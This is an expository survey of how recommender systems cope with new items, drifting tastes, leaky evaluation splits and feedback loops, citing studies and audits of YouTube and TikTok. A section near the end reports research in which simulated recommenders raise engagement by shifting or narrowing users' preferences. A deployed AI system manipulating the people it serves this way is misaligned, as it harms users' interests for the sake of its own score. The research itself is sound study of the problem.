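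A more basic weakness is that the meta-model learns from past errors. It can recognise more of the same mistakes, such as a surge in honest purchases of a kind that the classifier has wrongly flagged before, but it has no such examples for a new kind of fraud. Suppose thieves start to buy cheap subscriptions, and these purchases were almost always honest in the month when the meta-model was trained. The fraud classifier scores the payments as safe. The meta-model's training data contains thousands of cases where that decision was correct, so it predicts that the classifier is right again. PRODEM's estimates hardly change, and the bank learns of the fraud when cardholders notice the payments on their statements.

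## New items, new users and changing tastes in recommender systems

A recommender system learns about each user and item from recorded behaviour, so its predictions are poor when that record is short or out of date. This keeps happening because shops add products every day, new people sign up, and existing users develop new tastes. Slow feedback is usually not the cause, since the system typically records whether a user clicked within seconds, whereas a bank may wait months to learn whether a payment was fraudulent.

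### How a recommender represents users and items

Many recommenders build on matrix factorisation. The matrix is a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, and most of its cells are empty because nobody rates or clicks on everything. The model fills in the gaps by predicting user $u$'s rating of item $i$ as

$$\hat r_{ui} = \mu + b_u + b_i + p_u \cdot q_i$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all ratings, $b_u$ is how far above or below average this user tends to rate, and $b_i$ is how far above or below average people tend to rate this item. The vectors $p_u$ and $q_i$ are lists of learned numbers, often a few dozen. Multiplying them position by position and adding up the results gives a high number if the item suits the user. Nobody tells the model what the positions mean, though one may turn out to separate thrillers from comedies.

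For example, a film service might have an average rating of 3.5. Maya has an offset of 0.2 and the vector (1.0, −0.5), and Tom has an offset of −0.1 and the vector (−0.8, 0.6). An established thriller has an offset of 0.3 and the vector (0.8, −0.2). Maya's predicted rating for it is 3.5 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 4.9. A romantic comedy has an offset of 0.4 and the vector (−0.6, 0.4).

| | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
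| Established thriller | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Established romantic comedy | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Film added today | 3.7 | 3.4 |

The numbers in the last row contain no information about the new film. Training minimises the squared errors on past ratings plus a penalty on large values:

$$\sum_{(u,i)\,\in\,\text{log}} (r_{ui}-\hat r_{ui})^2 + \lambda\Big(\sum_u \big(b_u^2+\lVert p_u\rVert^2\big)+\sum_i \big(b_i^2+\lVert q_i\rVert^2\big)\Big)$$

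The cold-start problem for items arises because a film without ratings appears only in the penalty, which is smallest when the film's offset and vector are zero. Its predicted rating is therefore $\mu + b_u$, the same as for every other new film. For Maya this is 3.7, so even a new thriller that she would love ranks below every film she is predicted to rate higher than that.

The problem fades slowly. If people rate the film one point higher than predicted, its offset after $n$ ratings is $n/(n+\lambda)$, ignoring the vectors. With $\lambda = 5$, that is 0.17 after one rating, 0.5 after five and 0.8 after twenty. But a film that ranks low on everyone's list gets few ratings.

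Training a recommender on clicks can put a new item at an even greater disadvantage. LightGCN is a graph-based model that *Distributionally Robust Graph Out-of-Distribution Recommendation via Diffusion Model* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses as a starting point. It learns from pairs made up of an item the user has interacted with and a random item the user hasn't. Training raises the first item's score relative to the second's. An item in the catalogue with no clicks can only be the second item in a pair, so training pushes its score down as if users had rejected it.

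For a new user, $b_u$ and $p_u$ are zero and the predicted ratings are $\mu + b_i$, so all new users get the same list of generally well-liked items. Sequential recommenders reduce this problem by calculating a user's vector from the latest items in their history, so the list can change after one click, without retraining. The model must still have learned something about the clicked item.

### What content features add

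A recommender can also calculate an item's vector from its description. It learns a matrix $W$ that turns features $x_i$, such as the genre, the words in a summary or numbers extracted from a poster, into a vector $q_i = Wx_i$. If $W$ places thrillers near (0.8, −0.2), Maya's predicted rating for a new thriller rises from 3.7 to 4.6. The prediction now reflects Maya's tastes, but it is the same for every new film with that description, whether or not the film is any good.

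Content features are therefore most useful before much data on people's behaviour has accumulated. *What Survives the Stress Test?* (2026), a summary of 18 journal papers, describes an experiment in which Tamm and Aljanaki gave music recommenders features from pretrained audio models. For songs with a listening history, the best such system it mentions reached an NDCG of 0.052, compared with 0.063 for a model that used only listening data. NDCG runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right items are near the top of the list. The two systems differed in design, so the audio features may not explain the whole gap. For new songs, the methods ranked in a different order, and no single audio model was best on every measure.

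Features can also be missing, as when a seller uploads a product without a photo or a film has a poster but no summary. *What Survives the Stress Test?* also reports tests by Ganhör and colleagues on recommenders that combine several kinds of content. When only one kind was available for MovieLens-1M, a set of film ratings, a conventional design that processes each kind separately had an NDCG of 0.087, while a design that uses the same network for all kinds reached 0.185. The shared network was significantly better in only 16 of the 31 configurations tested.

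Some newer recommenders give each item a short sequence of codes based on its content, called a semantic ID, and recommend an item by generating its codes one at a time. In principle, they could recommend a new item whose codes already appear in older items. *Can Generative Recommendation Reach Cold Items?* (2026) points out that earlier research on these systems mostly used a fixed set of items, while in real use the codes and their combinations change over time. A combination that never occurred in training may get a very low probability even if it describes exactly what the user wants.

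### Seasons, trends and promotions

Tastes change even when items and users have long histories. If a customer bought sandals and sunscreen in July, a recommender without the date as an input will still rank sandals above boots in November because of those purchases. Adding the date helps with seasonal changes but not with a trend that has never happened before, such as the rush for masks in 2020.

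Operators often deal with this by retraining the recommender every day or every hour on the latest data. But recent data can be misleading too. If a shop halves the price of luxury handbags for a day, many people who never buy luxury goods will buy one. A recommender updated that night may fill their recommendations with handbags the next day, when the price is back to normal.

Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied such changes in *ELBO_TDS*, a collaboration between the online marketplace Shopee and two Singapore universities. They first measured how much the inputs of a large shopping recommender change from day to day. All the inputs fluctuated, but they drifted little over time. The researchers concluded that preferences vary around a stable core over a short period.

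One of their figures is weaker evidence for this than they suggest. They call an item's three-day average click rate stable because, for most items, its standard deviation is less than four times its mean. An item clicked in only one of 17 periods has a ratio of exactly four. Many items may have much lower ratios, but a ratio below four doesn't show that an item's click rate is stable.

Their method creates altered copies of each training example to imitate these fluctuations. It moves statistics such as the click rate up or down a little, hides parts of the user's history, and drops some categories. The model then learns to give all the copies similar vectors, because the user and the item are still the same. If that were the only requirement, it could give everyone the same vector, so it must also be able to reconstruct the original inputs from the vector. The total loss is

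$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \alpha\,(L_{\text{reconstruction}} + L_{\text{similarity}})$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the additional requirements count. The altered copies make the model rely less on the exact value of a number that will be different tomorrow.

On 13 days of shopping data, with the last day used for testing, the method raised the ROC-AUC from 0.798 to 0.804 for clicks and from 0.892 to 0.893 for purchases. Three methods designed to learn only relationships that hold in every period did worse than ordinary training, scoring 0.778 to 0.783 for clicks. This suggests that ignoring relationships that change can remove a lot of useful information.

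On KuaiRand-1K, a public set of short-video data, the ROC-AUC for predicting likes was 0.911 with the new method and 0.905 with ordinary training. But when Zhu and colleagues calculated ROC-AUC within groups, normally one per user, the values were only 0.519 and 0.509, and random guessing gives 0.5. Most of the apparent accuracy seems to come from distinguishing users who like many videos from users who like few, which doesn't help to choose a video for a particular user.

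In a two-week live test, the new method increased sales value per user by 2.33%, and human raters judged the results 0.2% more relevant. During the test, a major promotion suddenly changed what people bought. The ordinary model's accuracy dropped sharply, while the new model's stayed more stable and recovered faster, although the paper shows this only in a chart. The paper gives no margin of error for the sales gain, which may be smaller in weeks without a promotion.

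Both systems in the live test learned continually from new data, so the 2.33% doesn't measure how much an outdated recommender loses. An experiment in *Time to Split* (Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2025) gives a better indication. A sequential recommender trained on Amazon reviews of beauty products had an NDCG of 0.022 without roughly the last two months of data before the test, and 0.040 with them. Those months enlarged the training set by only about a tenth, so most of the improvement probably came from the data being more recent, including reviews of newly released products.

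### When popularity changes

Popularity affects every user's list, because the item offset $b_i$ is part of every score. Suppose last summer's hit song has an offset of 0.9, although people would now rate it only 0.2 above average. A newer song has an offset of 0.1 but should now have an offset of 0.6. If a listener's vector matches the new song better by 0.3, the old hit still scores 0.5 higher. With up-to-date offsets, the new song would score 0.7 higher.

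Zhao and colleagues tested how much performance depends on stable popularity. They ran twelve recommenders on data from the review site Yelp, with and without a change in popularity between training and test, and on a recipe dataset called Food, with and without a split by time. They measured recall@20, the share of the items a user chose that appear in the top 20 recommendations. SimGCL, DR-GNN and their own method, DRGO, are all graph-based, like LightGCN.

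| Model | Yelp, no shift | Yelp, popularity shift | Food, no shift | Food, time shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 0.091 | 0.0035 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
| SimGCL | 0.112 | 0.0106 | 0.037 | 0.041 |
| DR-GNN | 0.102 | 0.0076 | 0.051 | 0.044 |
| DRGO | 0.121 | 0.0168 | 0.052 | 0.050 |

On Yelp, LightGCN lost 96% of its recall when popularity changed. DRGO did 58% better than the next best method under this shift, but its result was still 86% lower than without the shift. On Food, where the shift was over time, LightGCN lost 22% and DRGO lost 5%. The change in the Yelp test is probably more abrupt than most changes in a real catalogue.

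SimGCL's recall on Food was higher with the time shift than without it. The two test sets must therefore differ in difficulty for reasons other than the shift, and that difference could easily account for a loss of 5%. The tables also contain impossible values. They list a model called InvCF as finding 4.25% of the right recipes in its top 10 but only 4.10% in its top 20, which can't be right because the top 20 includes the top 10. The drop on Yelp is too large, and too similar across models, for errors of this size to explain it.

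DRGO uses distributionally robust optimisation. Instead of minimising the average loss on the log, it minimises the worst average loss over a set of similar distributions:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q:\,D(Q,P)\le\rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[L(y,f_\theta(x))\big]$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of the training data, $D$ is a distance between distributions, and $\rho$ limits how far $Q$ may be from $P$. In practice, training gives more weight to groups of users whose behaviour the model predicts badly. But some behaviour is hard to predict because the clicks were accidental. Zhao and colleagues found that when more than 20% of the data was noise, an earlier method of this type did worse than plain LightGCN, so DRGO tries to remove the noise first.

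They also used KuaiRec, another short-video dataset, to test exposure shift, a change in which items users get to see. Most logs contain reactions only to items that a platform chose to show, but in this test set reactions are missing at random. Scores rose under the shift, with LightGCN's recall@20 going from 0.027 to 0.112 and its NDCG@10 from 0.017 to 0.510.

Exposure shift may still hurt performance, but the two KuaiRec tests can't show by how much. An NDCG of 0.510 suggests that about five of the top ten videos were right. Recall for the top 10 was only 0.074, so those five were about 7% of all the right answers, and a typical user had around 70. With that many right answers, a recommender can easily get some into its top 10. Comparisons within the shifted test are meaningful, though, and DRGO's recall@20 in that test was 0.197, well above LightGCN's.

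### When the person behind an account changes

A user's life can change while the rest of the data stays the same. Someone who orders wine every two weeks may stop drinking. The only sign in the shop's log is a lack of orders, which is weak evidence at first. If the orders used to come at random intervals averaging two weeks, the chance of a gap of at least three weeks is $e^{-1.5}$, or 22%. For eight weeks it is $e^{-4}$, or 2%. For the first month or two, the log provides little evidence of a change, so the recommender will keep ranking wine near the top. A new baby, a new diet or a move to another city can cause the same kind of error. New purchases help the recommender adapt sooner, but years of earlier ones may outweigh them.

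Standard tests can easily miss this. Gusak and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which of a user's later actions a model has to predict, and found that models scored lower on the first action after the cut-off date than on later ones. The first action often came after a long break, with a median of four days for a music service and 245 days for MovieLens-20M, a larger set of film ratings. They advise against testing on it because such gaps are unusual in the data, which is reasonable for measuring the average recommendation. But users returning after a long break are also the most likely to have changed circumstances, so this test may be the best available for this type of failure.

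A shared account combines several people's tastes in one vector. Suppose a parent's tastes would give the vector (1, 0) and a child's (0, 1), and they watch equally often, so the account's vector is (0.5, 0.5). A crime drama at (1, 0) and a cartoon at (0, 1) each get a match of 0.5, while a family adventure at (0.7, 0.7) gets 0.7. The adventure ranks first, although the parent watching alone would prefer the drama and the child would prefer the cartoon. More data from the account makes the average more precise but doesn't show who is watching.

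If the child is at home all day during the school holidays, the account's activity changes even though neither person's tastes have. A recommender without separate profiles will treat this as concept drift. Sequential recommenders work better once someone has started watching, because two cartoons in a row make it likely that the viewer is the child, but they have no such evidence when the app opens.

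### A new country or product line

When a service opens in another country, it gets thousands of new users and items at once. A second model trained on the new country's data can't be combined directly with the first, because the vectors of separately trained models aren't comparable. Applying the same rotation to every vector in a model leaves every product $p_u \cdot q_i$ unchanged, so the directions are arbitrary. A coordinate that separates thrillers from comedies in one model may not do so in the other. Connecting the two models requires shared users, shared items or content features.

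The main danger of using a single model for both countries is that the larger country's ratings dominate. If 95% of a film's ratings come from the old country, the film's offset mostly reflects tastes there. New users in the new country have no vectors yet, so the model recommends the old country's favourites to them. Local films rank lower because few people have rated them.

A bookshop that starts selling garden tools has familiar customers but unfamiliar items. Each customer's vector is based on books, and the tools have vectors of zero, so even a keen gardener will see novels first. Gardening books could link customers to the tools, but only if the model uses the products' descriptions. *What Survives the Stress Test?* mentions a model by Yi and Ounis that uses several kinds of content and was still 5.8% to 8.3% better than its competitors after moving from online shopping to short videos.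 These gains are relative, so they don't show how well any of the models worked after the move.

### Tests that let a recommender learn from the future

Many published results hide these problems because of how researchers divide their data into training and test sets. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, reviewed 517 papers with 1,497 combinations of paper and dataset:

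| How the data were divided | Share |
|---|---|
| At random | 35.8% |
| One random action per user as the test | 21.2% |
| Each user's last action as the test | 14.5% |
| By time, for all users together or for each separately | 12.3% |
| A ready-made split | 8.4% |
| A mixture, or cross-validation | 4.1% |
| Not stated | 3.7% |

In 57% of cases, the test did not account for the order of events. If someone watches episodes 3, 4 and 5 of a series, a random split may put episodes 3 and 5 in the training data and episode 4 in the test. Episode 4 is then trivial to predict, but a real recommender would have had to predict it before the person watched episode 5. A random split can be acceptable if the aim is only to fill gaps in a fixed table of ratings.

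Testing on each user's last action, usually called leave-one-out, keeps that user's later actions out of the training data, but the data can still include what other users did later. Suppose a series comes out in October, and one user's last recorded action is to watch it on the first day. The training data run until December and include thousands of other users who watched it, so the model has a large offset and a well-trained vector for the series and ranks it first. On release day, both would have been zero, so the test has turned a cold-start problem into an easy case.

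The leak can also lower a model's score. If another user left the service in March, the model may recommend the October series when predicting their last action, even though the series didn't exist yet. *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation* (2020) found that models do recommend such future items, and that their recommendations differ more from those of a model without the leak as the amount of future data grows.

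A global split, which is a temporal split with the same cut-off date for all users, prevents both errors. *Ocean4Rec* (2026) applies one carefully to films and programmes on demand. Its user profiles and candidate lists use data up to 31 March 2026, and its test covers 1 to 27 April. Each title's age is measured on 31 March, and the model uses no later information about popularity.

Even with a global split, preparing the data can leak later information into training. *What Makes a Good Semantic ID for Generative Recommendation?* (2026) uses a global split, but only after removing users and items with fewer than five interactions. An item with two interactions before the cut-off and three after it stays in the training data only because of the later three. Mancino and colleagues recommend basing such filters on the training data alone. The semantic-ID study also removes new items from the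 correct answers, so a recommender's score would not drop if it could never suggest a new item.

The way the data is split can greatly affect how many new users a test includes. *SplitLight* (2026), which presents a tool for checking recommender datasets, found no new users or items in the leave-one-out tests it examined. With a global split that put the last tenth of interactions in the test, new users made up 82.6% of test users in MovieLens-20M and 100% in two shopping datasets.

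### Which methods still come out ahead

Gusak and colleagues found that 77.3% of 75 recent papers on sequential recommenders used leave-one-out. They compared it with several global splits on eight datasets, using three models with more than a hundred settings each. They treated one global split as the realistic standard. In it, the model predicts each of a user's later actions in turn, with all earlier actions available. They measured agreement between tests by Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests rank all the models and settings the same way.

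| Test | Agreement with the most realistic test | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Global split, one random later action | 0.91 | 96% |
| Global split, last action | 0.83 | 92% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.71 | 86% |
| Global split, first action | 0.62 | 81% |
| Global split, all later actions as one set | 0.43 | 72% |

The last column is calculated from the correlation, assuming no ties. Leave-one-out puts about one pair in seven in the wrong order, but most of those mistakes involve weaker settings. When Gusak and colleagues compared only the best version of each model, leave-one-out gave nearly the same order as the realistic test.

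The choice of prediction target made a bigger difference than the leak. On MovieLens-1M, a model called SASRec+ came first at predicting the next action and last at predicting all later actions at once. Both tests use the same cut-off date, so neither leaks. A shop that sends a monthly catalogue might reasonably care more about the second test, which has the lowest agreement in the table.

Two papers also suggest that global splits change models' scores more than how the models rank. *Learning the Platform, Not the Learner* (2026) compares personalised recommenders for online courses with simple models that follow the usual sequence of activities. Under a global split, the best simple model's score fell to between 12% and 88% of its previous score, depending on the dataset, but its comparison with the personalised models stayed broadly similar. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Graph Heuristic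 Reveals Shortcut-Solvable Benchmarks for Sequential Recommendation* (2026), a simple rule beat more complex learned models on five of six datasets under a global split, consistent with its leave-one-out results. A company that used leave-one-out might therefore choose the right model but badly overestimate how well it will work.

A single cut-off date may also be unrepresentative, for instance if it falls just before Christmas. *RecNextEval* (Ng, Khoo and Sun, 2026) uses a series of dates instead. A model might train on data from January and February, predict March, update on the March data and then predict April. Someone who first appears in March counts as a new user that month and a known one in April. In a small demonstration with film ratings and seven periods, the ranking of three simple methods varied from period to period, and rules based on recent popularity remained competitive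 with one based on similarities between items.

A cut-off date between training and test data does not prevent leakage if a language model was pretrained on the test data, and *Benchmark Leakage Trap* (2026) shows one repeating answers it had memorised.

Even without leaks, a test is a poor measure of how well a model handles changing tastes if the order of events in the data hardly matters. *What Survives the Stress Test?* describes an experiment in which Klenitskiy and colleagues shuffled users' histories in 19 datasets. The sequential model SASRec+ lost 86% of its NDCG, a measure of ranking quality, on a music dataset and 58% on MovieLens-20M, but it lost only 9% on Gowalla and gained 4% on Yelp. In *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026), shuffling the training data removed the advantage of sequential models, and SASRec, a related model, fell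 behind a simple method that looks for similar histories.

A large drop after shuffling does not prove that a dataset captures changing tastes either. According to Gusak and colleagues, the median time between a user's consecutive ratings is 11 seconds in MovieLens-20M and zero in MovieLens-1M. People were clearly rating films they had seen long before. The order of their ratings probably depends partly on the order in which the website listed the films.

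## How recommender systems change the data they learn from

A recommender system partly creates its own training data. It chooses which items to show, users can react only to those items, and engineers train the next version on the reactions. That version then chooses what to show next. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney et al., 2017) describes this cycle as a feedback loop. It points out that many researchers still judge recommenders by accuracy on held-out data, which can't capture the loop's full effects.

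### How a ranker gets stuck on a wrong estimate

Suppose a news site publishes two articles, A and B, and 10% of readers would click on each. The site shows each article ten times. By chance, A gets two clicks and B gets none. An article with a 10% click rate has a 35% chance of getting no clicks in ten showings. From then on, the site always shows the article with the higher estimated click rate.

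| | Showings of A | Clicks on A | Estimate for A | Showings of B | Clicks on B | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 2 | 20% | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Later | 100 | 11 | 11% | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Much later | 10,000 | 1,001 | 10% | 10 | 0 | 0% |

The estimate for A falls to its correct value but never to B's 0%, so the site never shows B again. More cautious estimates don't help. If the site treats every new article as though it already had one click from ten showings, the estimates start at 15% for A and 5% for B. A's estimate then settles near 10%, so the site still doesn't show B. The same could happen if B were the better article, because even with a true click rate of 20%, it would have an 11% chance of getting no clicks in its ten showings.

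A recommender that learns from its own log corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates, because the site collects data only on the items it shows. Suppose a site shows item A instead of item B because its model underestimates B. The site's own tests won't reveal the error, since the recent log contains only showings of A, which the model predicts correctly. A new model that would have shown B gets no credit, because the log has no recent clicks on B. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) cites an experiment by Jadidinejad and colleagues that found this kind of bias. Models trained or tested on a deployed recommender's log correlated strongly with that recommender, and the data favoured popular items if the recommender did.

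Chaney and colleagues simulated the feedback loop for a whole catalogue. In their model, as described in *T-RECS* (2021), a paper on a tool for such simulations, each item has a true value for each user. Users know that value only imperfectly and pick one item from a recommended list, partly based on its position. Over 100 steps, the loop made users' behaviour more alike without a corresponding gain in the value they got from their choices.

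That result depends heavily on how one measures similarity. The measure compares pairs of similar users. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) reports that changing one line of code out of hundreds, so that users were paired by their true preferences, led a replication to very different conclusions about whether recommenders make users more alike.

### Exploration and exposure weighting

The simplest remedy is to show some items at random, much as a bank can let through a few payments it would otherwise decline to learn whether they were fraudulent. If the news site picks an article at random for 10% of its readers, B gets 5% of all showings. After 2,000 readers, B has about 100 more showings and ten clicks, and its estimated click rate has risen to 9%.

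Exploration loses few clicks when the choice is between two equally good articles, but most items in a large catalogue don't suit a given user. If users click on 10% of recommended items and 2% of random ones, showing random items 5% of the time loses about 4% of all clicks. A site can reduce this loss by exploring mainly items it has rarely shown, since their estimated click rates are the least certain.

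*Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) cites research by Vombatkere and colleagues suggesting that 30% to 50% of TikTok's main feed reinforces a user's known interests and the rest introduces something new. But the system may pick the new content by predicted clicks rather than at random, in which case an item with a low early estimate still won't appear.

The other standard remedy is to weight the reactions, as a bank can weight released payments, so that those to rarely shown items count more. Let $p_{ui}$ be the probability that the system shows item $i$ to user $u$, and let $M$ be the number of all possible pairs of users and items. The weighted average loss is

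$$\hat R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{shown}} \frac{L(y_{ui},\hat y_{ui})}{p_{ui}}$$

A user-item pair appears in the sum with probability $p_{ui}$, and its loss is multiplied by $1/p_{ui}$ when it does, so on average the pair contributes its own loss. The estimate therefore equals, on average, the loss over all pairs, including those the system didn't show. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) is an early paper on this method for recommenders.

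The drawback of exposure weighting is higher variance. A pair with loss $L$ contributes a variance proportional to $L^2(1-p)/p$, which is $L^2$ if $p$ is 0.5 and $999L^2$ if $p$ is 0.001. One accidental click on an item shown with probability 0.001 counts as much as 500 clicks on items shown with probability 0.5. Engineers can cap the weights, but a cap of 100 gives the rarely shown item only a tenth of its proper weight, which brings back part of the bias. If the probability is zero, as it was for B, the log contains no reactions to weight, so exposure weighting can't replace exploration.

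The probability that a person rates an item can be unknown. On a review site, people choose which items to rate, and they mostly rate things that interest them. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes methods that estimate these probabilities and then use a small set of unbiased ratings to correct them. Unbiased ratings are expensive to collect, so there are usually few of them.

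### Changes in the data and changes in users

In the example of the two articles, the readers' tastes stay the same and only the data change. A recommender might also change what people like, and the two can look identical in a log of clicks. Suppose football's share of a user's clicks rises from 20% to 60%:

| | Football's share of videos shown | Click rate on football | Click rate on other videos | Football's share of clicks |
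|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| The system shows more football | 60% | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| The user comes to like football more | 20% | 60% | 10% | 60% |

Clicks on football videos can rise because the recommender shows more of them or because users click on a larger share of those they see. Researchers can distinguish these two cases by counting the videos shown, but not explain why a user's click rate rose. The cause could be months of football recommendations or a World Cup. To find out, researchers have to compare similar users who had different recommenders. Football's share of clicks also rises if people who dislike football leave the service, even though no one's tastes have changed.

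### When retraining reaches a stable point

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of models that influence what they predict. Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$. Each round of retraining finds the best model for the data that the previous model produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\big[L(z;\theta)\big]$$

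A model is stable if retraining returns the same model. Suppose an item's click rate is 5% plus half its predicted click rate, because the system places items with higher predictions higher on the page. If the model first predicts 0%, the click rate is 5%. The retrained model predicts 5%, which raises the click rate to 7.5%, and later rounds approach 10%. At 10%, the prediction is correct and retraining changes nothing.

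Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the parameters change, $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. In the example, with squared error as the loss, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and $\gamma/\beta$ is 1. They also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any of the conditions is missing. Suppose drivers avoid a road when an app predicts it will be busy and crowd onto it otherwise. Retraining the app on the resulting traffic reverses its prediction each time, so it never converges.

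A stable model doesn't necessarily have the smallest error. In the click example, the average squared error is 0.09 at the stable prediction of 10%. If the system always predicted 0%, the item would stay far down the page and only 5% of users would click. The error would fall to 0.05 because hiding the item makes users' behavior easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close together under certain conditions, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which a stable point is arbitrarily worse than the optimum.

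The theory doesn't yet describe real recommenders well. Perdomo and colleagues' convergence proof requires a strongly convex loss, which rules out ordinary matrix factorisation because that method multiplies learned vectors together. They also assume that a model produces the same data whenever someone uses it, so users can't have lasting memories of earlier recommendations. Their experiment simulated loan applicants who alter details such as their number of credit lines, and didn't involve a recommender. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) uses a different approach to prove convergence for a broad class of algorithms that update continually and whose average disadvantage compared with the best fixed model shrinks to zero.

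### Recommenders that gain by changing their users

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study systems that could improve their results by changing their own inputs. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by learning to predict better or by making its readers more predictable. It might make them more predictable by driving away readers with varied interests (covariate shift in the user base) or by narrowing the interests of those who stay (concept drift).

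Krueger and colleagues argue that training a recommender only to predict the next click doesn't reward it for changing the data it will learn from, because the benefit comes later. But the way engineers select models can reward this. In their simulation, showing an article always increased a reader's interest in its topic, and how often readers used the service depended on how much the top article interested them. Some recommenders learned only in the ordinary way, while others also went through population-based training, a selection process that repeatedly replaced the worst fifth of 20 recommenders with copies of the best.

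Selection made predictions more accurate and also made readers' interests change faster and further. Krueger and colleagues had built the changes in readers into the simulation, so this finding is about the selection process. Selection increased the change only in recommenders that were over 60% accurate, and reduced it in less accurate ones. Moving the recommenders between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its earlier influence, worked in two simpler tests but not in the news simulation. A company that compares several versions of its recommender for weeks and keeps the most successful might create a similar incentive, though the simulation doesn't show that any company has.

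Recommenders trained to maximise engagement over a long period have a more direct incentive to change users' preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose preferences gradually adapt to the content they expect to see. Some preferences made users' choices more predictable, so a recommender could increase engagement by shifting users towards them. The paper compared a short-sighted recommender with two that planned ahead, one of which was penalised for changing preferences in ways that might be unwanted.

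| | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of chosen items by current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By the user's original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By the preferences the user would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The first row shows what an engagement measure would record, and the long-term recommender clearly scores best on it. Judged by the users' original preferences, however, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The short-sighted recommender also changed users' preferences, but less.

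The penalty worked, but Carroll and colleagues understate the loss of engagement when they call it slight. Engagement was 30% lower than with the unpenalised version, and also lower than with the short-sighted recommender. They designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they say that no one had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice. Their simulated users couldn't object or leave.

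### Whether YouTube and TikTok lead users to extreme content

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, distinguish between a filter bubble, in which people see mostly content they already agree with, and a rabbit hole, in which that content also becomes more extreme over time. Evidence of a filter bubble isn't enough to support the common claim that feedback loops draw users towards increasingly extreme content.

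Early research on YouTube seemed to support the claim. According to *Systematic review*, which covers studies of YouTube's recommendations, six of seven studies on the subject implicated the recommender in paths to extremist videos. One found that users could get from anti-extremist videos to extremist ones in two clicks, but that doesn't show how many users do. Liu and colleagues cite research that found many views of political videos came from links on other websites, and that people who watched extreme channels tended to be subscribed to them already.

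Researchers often use sock puppets, automated accounts that imitate users with chosen interests, to separate the recommender's effect from users' choices. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) ran 100,000 of them for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. YouTube recommended videos that matched each account's politics, and for right-leaning accounts the match became closer as they followed more recommendations. The videos didn't become meaningfully more extreme on a left–right scale, but a growing share came from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels, especially for right-leaning accounts. These results support the filter-bubble claim and give some support to the rabbit-hole claim, since a conspiracy channel can be harmful without being further left or right.

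Other audits disagree even about which political side YouTube favours. Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023) reach the conclusion in their title, *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, while Liu and colleagues cite a study by Brown and colleagues that found a centre-right bias for all users. Brown and colleagues used real people's accounts and Ibrahim and colleagues used bots, so they may have measured different things. Checking has also become harder because, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), YouTube's programming interface no longer supports the kind of study that researchers used to run.

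The strength of TikTok's personalisation varies by topic. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) ran 68 automated accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. Each account watched in full, liked and bookmarked the videos that a language model judged to fit its assigned topic and opinion, and skipped the rest. Personalisation was much stronger for cooking than for most of the divisive topics. For climate change and vaccines, TikTok tended to dilute the topic with neutral content rather than lead accounts down a rabbit hole.

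For US politics, however, TikTok reinforced interest in the topic, and the feeds drifted towards videos opposed to right-wing politics. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* had found a larger skew towards Republican content than views, likes and similar measures would predict. TikTok may have changed its system, but Pecher and colleagues suggest that the new direction may reflect events in the country. They also used only eight accounts for each combination of topic and opinion, split evenly between two versions of the test, so a few unusual feeds could have affected the results.

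### Experiments with real users

Liu and colleagues tested whether recommendations change people's minds, which sock puppets can't show. They ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 people on a website that imitated YouTube. In three of the experiments, participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more from recommendations. For some participants, three of every four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others the recommendations were evenly balanced. In the fourth experiment, participants watched sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

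The recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had no substantial effect on their political attitudes. The experiments are good evidence that one session of slanted recommendations doesn't radicalise most people. Each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, so they can't rule out effects from years of use. They also can't rule out effects on a small group of vulnerable users.

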